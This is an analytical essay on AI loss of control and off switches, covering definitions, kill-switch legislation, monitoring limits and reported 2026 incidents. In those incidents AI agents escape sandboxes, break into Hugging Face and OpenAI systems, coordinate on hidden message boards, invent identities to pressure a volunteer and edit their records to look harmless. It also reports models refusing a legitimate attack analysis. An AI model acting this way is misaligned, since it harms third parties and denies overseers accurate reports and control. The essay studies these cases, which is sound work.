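All of these can happen even when the off switch works perfectly. When someone says that people could have switched a system off, they are usually addressing only the first row, and even there they show only that the command was available. Stopping can also make things worse. Chin and colleagues describe a driver who takes a corner too fast, feels the rear wheels skid and brakes, which can send the car into a full spin. They use the example to illustrate how trying to regain full control at once can turn a small loss of control into a large one.

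Much of Barrett and colleagues' analysis is about why controllers give unsafe commands, or none. Some know that they should take an AI offline but depend on it for revenue or an essential service, or have staked their reputations on it. Others have an AI that acts too fast for them to react to, so they have to predict what it will do. A controller may also be wrong about what the AI is trying to do. In one scenario from the analysis, an AI obeys commands, including a shutdown command, only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Its operators might test the switch many times and find that it works, because on those occasions the AI had no reason to disobey.

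In a harder case from Barrett and colleagues, an AI disobeys a command because it has correctly worked out that obeying would put the system in a dangerous state its designers would have wanted to avoid. They still count this as a way of losing control, which seems right if control means that the AI carries out the operator's commands. It is less clear on Chin and colleagues' definition, because the operator may have wanted safety more than obedience, and the refusal kept the system safe. But an operator who sees only a refusal can't easily tell this AI from one that is protecting its own goals.

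Safety engineers also pay attention to how controls decay. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP accident model, found that organisations often become complacent when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. She warned investigators against fixing only what triggered the accident and leaving the organisation unchanged. An off switch that engineers tested at installation may no longer work two years later, or the only person with permission to use it may have left. Regular audits can catch these problems before anyone needs the switch.

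The method has limits when applied to AI. Barrett and colleagues studied only the simplest arrangement, in which human controllers directly oversee a system that contains an AI, and left out interactions between several agents. They also leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than people. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations, which a chief executive can control even though they are collectively cleverer than any one person. But an AI might think much faster than its controllers and copy itself, which the people in an organisation can't do.

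Aviation uses "loss of control" in two ways that correspond to the two sides of the argument about AI. It can mean an event, in which an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. Taken literally, this is a loss of control even if the pilot recovers and lands safely. Stix and colleagues also found the phrase used for a missing ability, when a remote pilot cannot command a drone, even though the drone might stay on course throughout. Someone who says an escaped agent was out of control is using the first meaning, and someone who answers that its operators could still command it to stop is using the second.

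Pilots' ability to recover matters a great deal in practice, however one defines "loss of control". In 2009, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, according to French accident investigators cited by Chin and colleagues. The unreliable readings ultimately led to a complete loss of control, and the aircraft crashed.

### Is missing a train a loss of control?

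If control is the ability to achieve one's goals, people lose it all the time. Chin and colleagues accept this, citing people who miss trains, companies that damage goods and governments that lose elections. These examples stretch their definition a little, because it requires people to achieve their goals reliably, not every time. A commuter who misses one train in ten years is arguably still in control of getting to work, but one who misses it every week isn't, and neither is a company whose agent has broken into a hospital. A term that covers both the commuter and the company may not pick out anything special about AI.

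Chin and colleagues say that losses of control existed long before AI, and that AI matters because its autonomy, speed, scale and opacity can weaken any of the four requirements. It can do this without taking control of anything. For example, if people flood the courts with AI-generated evidence, which is easy to fake but hard to check, judges may lose the ability to find out what happened, even though no AI is running the courts and there is no single system for the judges to switch off.

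They also see AI as different from earlier tools, at least in war, because it can take part in deciding what armies will do as well as change what they can do. Market concentration is a further concern, because three companies accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of them could affect many organisations at once.

These are good reasons to worry about AI, but most of them are differences of degree. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, ordinary trading programs with no AI in them set off one another and briefly sent share prices tumbling. Employees also take part in decisions and have goals of their own. So the broad definition works better for diagnosis than for warning. It helps an investigator find out which requirement failed, and for whom, but a minister who hears of a loss of control can't tell how serious it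 is. Stix and colleagues' worry about crying wolf applies to this definition more than to any of the official ones.

Chin and colleagues would ask the minister to find out whether the loss is recoverable. They borrow an idea from the mathematics of stability, which studies whether a system returns to its previous state after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, but one balanced on an upturned bowl rolls off. They want organisations to be more like the marble in the bowl, so that one failure dies away before it brings down everything else. Considering recoverability restores much of the seriousness that their definition takes out of the term. If control is relative to someone, recoverability must be too. The dental company could restore its bookings from a backup and call the incident recoverable, but a patient who had waited months for an operation might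 disagree.

According to Chin and colleagues' summary of his 2022 work, the philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that control has several dimensions. It can be direct or indirect, for instance, and robust or not. A developer with a switch on its own server has direct control, whereas a company that has to phone the developer has only indirect control. If the switch works only as long as the agent doesn't interfere with it, the developer's control is direct but not very robust. Two people who disagree about whether the developer was in control may each be right about a different dimension.

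Nyholm also questions whether more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may also be wrong. Another philosopher, Vacek, replied a year later that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Chin and colleagues don't need to settle this, because they think people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI. They compare this to a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog, without directing each sheep. If the dog starts chasing the sheep, the shepherd can call it off, but must then move the flock without it.

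## What must be true before a system can be halted at any time?

A shepherd can call off a dog only after seeing that it is chasing the sheep, and only if the dog is near enough to hear. People who say of an AI agent "we could have switched it off" are relying on similar conditions. For an off switch to protect anyone:

- somebody must notice that something is wrong
- they must know which system is responsible
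- somebody with the authority to stop it must be available
- the stop must reach every copy
- stopping must cost less than carrying on
- the harm must end when the system does

A system can be halted at any time only if all six conditions hold whenever trouble starts. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time.

### The conditions in practice

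In July the victim noticed the attack before the operator did. Automated monitoring can help operators notice sooner, but it misses some attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring software on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the software missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial, so it must have caught the other 12 in some trials but not in others. If a real agent attempted one of those 12, whether anyone knew to use the off switch would depend partly on luck.

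A victim can detect an attack without knowing who is behind it, as Hugging Face did. *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (Los Angeles Times) reports that leading American AI models refused to help the company analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the request as dangerous, so it used a Chinese model instead. Governments could face the same problem on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. An official who thinks a foreign government is attacking may prepare to retaliate when contacting a software company would be more useful.

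The authority to halt a system can be missing even when everyone agrees on the facts. The US government thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, so on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to the models going offline. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes this as improvising with a trade instrument that nobody had designed for AI emergencies. The government stopped the models, which suggests that it already has some power to do so, but export rules gave it no option between inaction and what Lieu calls "a shutdown felt around the world".

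A stop may also fail to reach every copy. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, imagines an agent that gets access to a cloud provider and starts running there, where its developer can no longer unplug it. He says the people paying for the machines may not know the agent is there, or the agent may be paying for them itself. The July agents did not move themselves this way.

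Stopping a system can harm people who had nothing to do with the fault. In 2024 one cybersecurity company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. That failure did not involve AI, but a developer that suddenly withdrew a model used by as many organisations might cause similar disruption.

Finally, the harm may outlast the system. Lieu mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 while trying to "fix" a problem with its credentials. Stopping the agent afterward would not have restored the data.

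Where a model runs largely determines how many of these conditions hold. The table compares a model that runs only on its developer's servers with one whose weights the developer has published.

| Condition | Developer hosts the model | Developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Often, but sometimes late | Depends on each user; the developer cannot watch |
| They know which system is responsible | Usually, once the developer checks its logs; an outside victim may not know | Often not, because anyone could be running a copy |
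| Someone has the authority to stop it | Usually, the developer | Each user, for their own copy; nobody, for all of them |
| The stop reaches every copy | Usually, unless someone has stolen the weights | No |
| Stopping costs less than carrying on | Usually for one agent; less often for a whole model | Usually for one copy |
| The harm ends with the system | Depends on what the system has done | Depends on what the system has done |

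The off switch is therefore a much better safeguard for hosted models, although even there it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem promptly or that shutdown will end the harm. Lieu compares the power to shut down AI to the power of the US Food and Drug Administration to order contaminated food off the shelves. The comparison suits a hosted model, but publishing weights is more like publishing a recipe, which no agency can recall from everyone who has copied it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the related point that once someone has trained a dangerous system, restrictions on training come too late, and governments have to concentrate on stopping people from running it.

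### The cost of delay

A simple formula shows how much of the damage depends on the switch itself:

H = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop) + A

H is the total harm and r is the damage the system does per hour. The three times, in hours, are how long people take to notice the problem, to decide what to do (which includes finding the right system and getting permission) and to carry out the stop. A is the damage that continues after the stop.

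Suppose an agent is leaking a company's customer records, which does $6,000 of damage an hour, or $100 a minute. After the stop, criminals use the leaked records to commit another $20,000 of fraud. The switch takes one minute to work. If nine days, or 216 hours, pass before somebody notices and decides to use it, the harm is:

6,000 × (216 + 1/60) + 20,000 = $1,316,100

If they notice and decide within ten minutes, it is:

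6,000 × (10/60 + 1/60) + 20,000 = $21,100

Both cases use the same switch, but the delay in the slow case makes the harm about 62 times as large. Replacing the one-minute switch with a one-second switch would save only about $98 in either case. In the slow case, the company would gain much more by spending its money on monitoring.

The formula simplifies by treating r and A as fixed. A longer leak would probably also lead to more fraud, which would make the nine-day delay even worse. But if an agent does all its damage in the first second, responding in ten minutes is no better than responding in nine days.

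That last possibility worried Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, 1960), he argued that people could be too slow to control their machines. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. He warned that if people start a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

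The formula can express Wiener's point as a deadline. If the company can tolerate at most L of harm, the three times together must not exceed:

(L − A) / r

With a limit of $50,000, the company in the example has (50,000 − 20,000) / 6,000 = 5 hours, which is long enough for a committee to meet. If the agent did damage 10,000 times as fast, the company would have 1.8 seconds. A committee couldn't use a switch in that time, and an individual probably couldn't either. The company would have to slow the agent down, install an automatic switch, or follow Wiener's advice and get the agent's purpose right beforehand.

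The July break-in lasted more than two days, so speed was only part of the problem. Another of Wiener's arguments fits that case better. He warned that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished, too late for their criticism to matter.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

Lieu points out that jet skis have kill switches. The switch usually has a cord attached to the rider, and if the rider falls off, the cord pulls out and the engine stops. This takes almost no time because nobody has to notice the fall or decide what to do about it. Most AI off switches are less convenient, because software has no equally simple sign that something has gone wrong.

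Developers are trying to get closer to being able to halt a system at any time by using several layers of software that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agent and cut off the resources it needs. OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Anthropic's monitoring can flag behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a person.

An automatic stop saves time but also halts harmless agents after false alarms. Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being right, checking it takes half an hour, and stopping an agent needlessly wastes $50,000 of work. At $6,000 of damage an hour, the average cost of waiting for the check is:

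0.1 × 6,000 × 0.5 = $300

The average cost of stopping immediately is:

0.9 × 50,000 = $45,000

On these numbers, waiting is better unless the agent would do more than $900,000 of damage an hour. This may be why a company would let people check most alarms and use automatic shutdown only for severe ones. But the calculation assumes that the agent does nothing irreversible during the half hour, and an operator may not know in advance whether this is true.

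Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled switches, while its co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and recommended continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The two proposals are compatible because monitoring would mainly help people notice a problem sooner, and a switch would mainly help them stop the system faster.

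### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, deals mainly with the authority and the technical means to stop a system. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after the bill becomes law to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The rules could also provide for milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

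The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
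- concealment of a system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Lieu describes the emergency power as applying to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but under the text it applies only after an incident. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems to, because a system might conceal something or pursue an unintended goal long before it does serious harm.

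The last item also bears on whether a system can be out of control if people can switch it off. The bill defines loss of control by the system's goal, so a system can meet the definition even if people can still stop it. The definition almost has to include such systems, because an order to shut down a system is useful only if the company can still obey it.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a completely new model, which earned nothing the year before, but "such technology" might instead mean all of a company's qualifying systems. A company that only publishes weights would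 probably fall outside the bill, since it doesn't host anything. The department would have to update these definitions every year and could use that power to close both gaps.

It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that agents on the public internet are no longer in a test, especially since the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The drafters may not have considered such a case, since the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the break-in.

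Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. An agent causing a hypothetical $100 of damage a minute could cause $2.16 million of damage in that time if the company didn't stop it and the government didn't know. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

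DW objects that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. To make them comply, the bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defies an emergency order. At that rate, a company with the minimum qualifying revenue could lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. By contrast, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, doesn't want any government to be in charge of the switch. The bill is unlikely to satisfy him, because although the company would operate the switch, the government could order the company to use it.

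In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final law. If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

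### Does a switch need a central point of control?

A common objection to all these plans is that they assume somebody can stop the system from one place. Axios notes that a powerful AI runs across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". Some coverage of the bill encouraged the idea of a single plug. The bill's text does not require companies to create "a single access point" for shutting AI down, although the Los Angeles Times reported that it did.

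The best reply is that one command can still stop many machines. A bank can block a stolen card in every shop at once because card readers check with the bank before accepting a payment. Similarly, a company that hosts a model can withdraw permission to run it on thousands of computers at once. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a hardware version, similar to Nitzberg's regular signal, in which AI chips work only with valid authorisation. A copy running on a stranger's computer would then stop when the authorisation ended, even if nobody knew where it was.

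This reply is convincing for hosted models, but much less so for copies that have spread. The think tank accepts that engineers would have to harden existing versions of the mechanism against sophisticated attempts to bypass it, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced AI chip. Chips already sold without it would keep working. Whoever controlled the authorisations could shut down a rival's hospitals as well as its rogue agents, which gives countries a good reason to refuse to take part.

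### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if a catastrophic AI had already spread around the world. He excludes cutting the power to data centres because it is a local measure, which leaves three options that might work globally and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and could burn out the electronics that the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The computers might still survive, because a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse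 tenfold and data centres may offer similar protection.

Vermeer lists four conditions for such an attack to make sense. The pulses would have to damage enough equipment, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, and the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to not retaliate, even though the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. The pulses could wreck the power grid while shielded robots or backed-up copies of the AI survived, leaving people worse off.

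Shutting down the internet would be less violent. Governments could interfere with the protocols that direct traffic between networks, disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect cables and other equipment. This would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but any copy already running on a computer could keep running there. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even a partial one would interrupt essential services.

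The remaining option is to release a specialised AI that hunts for the rogue one. This would be more selective than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated rogue AI. The specialised AI could also get out of control, and people would then have two systems to stop.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread this far, so preventing the spread matters most. He also wants governments to coordinate their plans before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would probably fail. The participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that widely. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, infrastructure that could withstand one, and a detailed response plan that officials had already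 written.

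## Were the 2026 incidents a loss of control if people could still intervene?

People who deny that the 2026 incidents were a loss of control usually start from the fact that the agents could be stopped without shutting down the internet. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents by cutting off their access, and a week later OpenAI ended the runs that were attacking its own systems.

### The argument that people kept control

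Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor is about to join the University of California, Berkeley. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they described AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They returned to the question in September 2026, in an essay of more than 13,000 words on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They still don't think humans are losing control of AI, and The Indian Express gives three reasons:

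- the agents were still trying to complete tasks they had been given
- humans could intervene
- there is little evidence so far that the agents had lasting goals of their own

If all three are true, the incidents look like a failure to supervise a powerful tool, and the remedy is better supervision.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless refer repeatedly to "loss-of-control incidents". They use "control" to mean the safeguards outside an AI system, as opposed to its alignment. So an agent that gets past those safeguards has caused a loss-of-control incident, whatever it was trying to do and whether or not someone later stopped it. They can therefore accept that OpenAI lost control of some agents in July and still deny that people are losing control of AI in general.

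Their essay tries to reconcile two groups. AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment and expect worse ones as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity practitioners have mostly seen them as the result of companies skipping basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the second group, because they think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They also think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they don't think control is a solved problem that needs only 30-year-old security methods, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

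Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the incidents as a new case of an old problem, in which machine-learning systems find "reward hacks", shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but violate what the designers intended. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, she thinks the agents were asked to hack and did so, and she is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents dangerous tools.

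In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that the agents run on a program called a harness, which gives a language model a hacking challenge and prompts it for the next step. The harness carries out that step, sends back the result and prompts the model again, sometimes for days. Newport says language models produce text that would be plausible in their training data but may not respect human norms. This leads to invented quotations in a chatbot, and can lead to a break-in when the harness has hacking tools. He compares such agents to a dog with a weedwhacker, a motorised grass trimmer, strapped to its back. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, he says, the owner should admit that strapping the trimmer to the dog was stupid.

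Newport's explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI's training had apparently made the behaviour more likely. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards after doing so. The agents were also sometimes aware of the norm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that describes the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then adds "Yet goal solution." If this objection was just more plausible text, as Newport could say, then a model's failure to object would be equally poor evidence that it lacked the norm.

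Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Scientific American* that the incidents involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute did so on purpose. In each case, nobody was monitoring properly. The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that many models besides OpenAI's could have done the same. Other models may have had the ability, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. The newer models may have differed mainly in persistence.

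### The argument that OpenAI lost control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the agents that had broken into Hugging Face came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well.

OpenAI's account supports the core of this. Between 13 and 19 July, agents got into its internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported its virtual machines. But one research cluster isn't obviously a large part of OpenAI, and OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected. "Came back" is also doubtful, since at least some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model. METR did not investigate this attack, so what the public knows about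 its extent comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's staff also kept enough access to stop the runs and delete the accounts the agents had created. They were like a householder who finds that a burglar has copied the keys. The householder can still get in and change the locks, but can't keep the burglar out until then. Whether that counts as losing control of the house depends on whether control has to be exclusive.

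Russell accepts that the agents were working on their assigned task. He says they broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had asked them to do well in a cybersecurity exam. He therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of what the agents were doing, but he still thinks it was a loss of control.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues developed their three degrees of loss of control. He is more concerned with the agents' methods than with their goal. They repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised, whenever those methods looked useful. He told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix, rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it and still can't.

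Companies' incentives may be more mixed than this suggests, because they want agents that obey their limits but also don't give up on difficult work. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. A company could therefore make the problem worse while trying to improve its product.

Hobbhahn's point about routes is stronger, and two cases support it. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests on seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests. Some prompts were misconfigured, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier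 activity to make it look harmless.

In the other case, which didn't begin as a hacking test, OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could propose a change publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This case doesn't fit Mitchell's explanation that people asked the agents to hack, but it might fit her broader explanation that systems find shortcuts to their goals.

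### What a Level 2 rating means

On 6 August, before OpenAI and METR published their reports, the Institute for Security and Technology rated three of the incidents Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. People who think the incidents were a loss of control can cite this rating, but it reflects how far the warning signs had spread, not whether anyone had lost the ability to stop the agents.

The institute agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the agents seemed focused on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, rather than on any broader goal. Operators could have changed the three conditions it found in all the incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a way to reach the internet.

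The rating may be too low by the institute's own criteria. Its February scale lists two or more warning signs together as a condition for Level 3, and in August the institute identified deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources in the UK case alone. The institute might reply that the incidents began as tests in which developers had removed some of the usual safeguards. A pattern of such behaviour among ordinary customers' agents would be stronger evidence for a higher level.

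### Can people intervene in something they don't know about?

If someone goes on holiday and leaves the bath running, the water is not under control. They could have turned it off at any time only in the sense that the tap worked.

"Humans could intervene" has the same two senses. OpenAI had the means to end the runs during the Hugging Face break-in, because they were on its own computers, but it didn't know what was happening, so nobody there could decide to stop the attack. Hugging Face did intervene, but only by defending its own servers. If control includes being able to act when it matters, the second premise is false of OpenAI from 11 to 13 July.

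It fits other parts of the record better. When an internal team saw unauthorised internet access in May, OpenAI could have stopped the run but misjudged whether to do so. On 19 July staff noticed an attack and began stopping runs the same day, but even this was slow, as they took five and a half hours to begin.

OpenAI also interfered with the agents at least once without fully understanding what it was doing. In early July it repaired the software service they were using as a message board by rebuilding it, which wiped the board as a side effect. If METR is right that an outside process probably killed many of the attacking agents on 12 July, that stop was also useful, but nobody had ordered it because of the attack. On Chin and colleagues' account, control requires reliably getting what one wants, so lucky stops like these are poor evidence of control.

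The agents had a working message board again by 8 July, after OpenAI had deleted the earlier one. The agents that set up the new boards came from runs launched after the deletion, and the one that started the main board didn't know that others had started another five hours earlier. Scientific American describes the agents as re-creating the deleted board, which makes them sound determined to resist, but they were finding similar weaknesses independently. Ending every run in early July therefore wouldn't have prevented the next batch from doing the same.

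Anthropic's delay was probably longer than OpenAI's. After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its models had got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found it about three months later, when it was too late for an off switch to prevent anything.

### Whose task were the agents doing?

An AI agent can be working on its assigned task and still be out of control, at least if control covers methods as well as goals. A debt collector who breaks a window and takes a television is still pursuing the goal his employer gave him, but that doesn't mean his employer controlled how he pursued it. The rules of OpenAI's test covered methods too, since they told each agent to use one particular flaw in its target.

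The agents were also only partly doing tasks that people had given them. Agents on the message board gave one another work. One coordinator, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents often passed parts of these on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with PHASEONE[big]. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as the most important evidence that AI no longer always waits for a person to decide what work it should do.

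Some of this work did not benefit the agent responsible. The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. So they left behind scripts that would then send information about the scorer to the board. These scripts could only help other agents, and a fault in one could make the agent that left it fail its own test. One agent described this as "altruistic". Other agents looked for those that had nearly run out of computing budget and pressed them to take part in risky experiments.

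In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra lists this among the things she had been wrong about. She was one of METR's investigators but wrote the post in a personal capacity. She considers the incident far more severe than earlier documented cases, because of both what the agents were trying to do and what they achieved. A commenter on her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, since the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, using communication and concealment because they helped.

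That explanation doesn't cover an agent that risks its own score for others. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and a researcher suggested to METR that this might explain why they helped. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One agent paused because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. It seems to have been obeying the wrong party rather than pursuing a settled goal of its own.

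There is also little sign that the agents wanted to keep themselves running. Some tried to reset their own containers, the closed environments in which they ran, because this would erase recent activity from their transcripts. A reset would also have returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, which an agent that cared mainly about its own survival would probably have avoided.

The third premise, that there is little evidence of lasting goals, therefore seems reasonable for individual agents, but it is less clearly true of the group. The agent that started the main board sent its notes to PHASEONE[big], which had the same original task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE[big] organised many others to continue the research. If someone had ended only the first agent, the others could have carried on the project.

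Not every agent joined the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. A few took destructive steps to prevent the transfer of private data. It is hard to say whether this is reassuring, because the models could refuse, but their operators couldn't predict which agents would.

### Can an operator be negligent and still lose control?

Negligence often causes a loss of control, so it can't be a reason to deny that one happened. A driver who looks at a phone and skids off the road has been negligent and has lost control of the car. Similarly, under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner commits an offence if their dog is "dangerously out of control". Newport is right that we should blame the person who attached the weedwhacker, but the dog that jumps the fence is still out of control.

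If a simple precaution would have prevented the break-in, we can learn little from the break-in about whether a careful company could control the same agents. OpenAI's later experiments give this argument some support. When OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also failed to run its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on the tests involved in the incident.

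But some precautions were in place. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Its claim that its current monitoring would have caught them before the break-in also needs some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and an attack it has already studied is easier to recognise than a new one.

If California's allegations are true, the incident of 20 September would be a better test because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Monitoring caught that escape quickly, but staff were slow to stop the run. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better controls help but control isn't yet a solved problem.

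### Disagreements about facts and about words

Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the July record, because the definitions give different verdicts on the Hugging Face break-in:

| Definition | Was the break-in a loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, if losing one ability is enough | Yes | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents |
| EU Code of Practice, if people must lose all three | No | OpenAI could still modify the model |
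| UN panel, as Hindustan Times paraphrases it | Unclear | It depends on whether people can "stop" an agent they don't know about |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents operated beyond their intended scope |
| Stix and colleagues | Probably not | The known damage looks more like a deviation |

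OpenAI's wording allows for two meanings of "loss of control". It calls the break-in a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but uses "real loss of control" for something increasingly capable models could allow. Hobbhahn can also take the incidents "extremely seriously" even if they were only deviations under his organisation's scheme.

Other disagreements are about facts, and no choice of definition can settle them. Investigators could find out more about how much of OpenAI's infrastructure the agents controlled on 19 July. Experiments could help establish whether agents help one another because of team training, and whether they still break rules under strong safeguards.

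In August, the Institute for Security and Technology asked for one such piece of evidence, the instructions given to the agents, to determine whether badly written rules explained the models' behaviour. For OpenAI, METR reported that the instructions excluded the methods the agents used, so the rules were not to blame. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions were partly to blame because they said there was no internet access and set no limits on which systems the models could enter. Even so, Mythos 5 recognised that uploading its malicious package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead.

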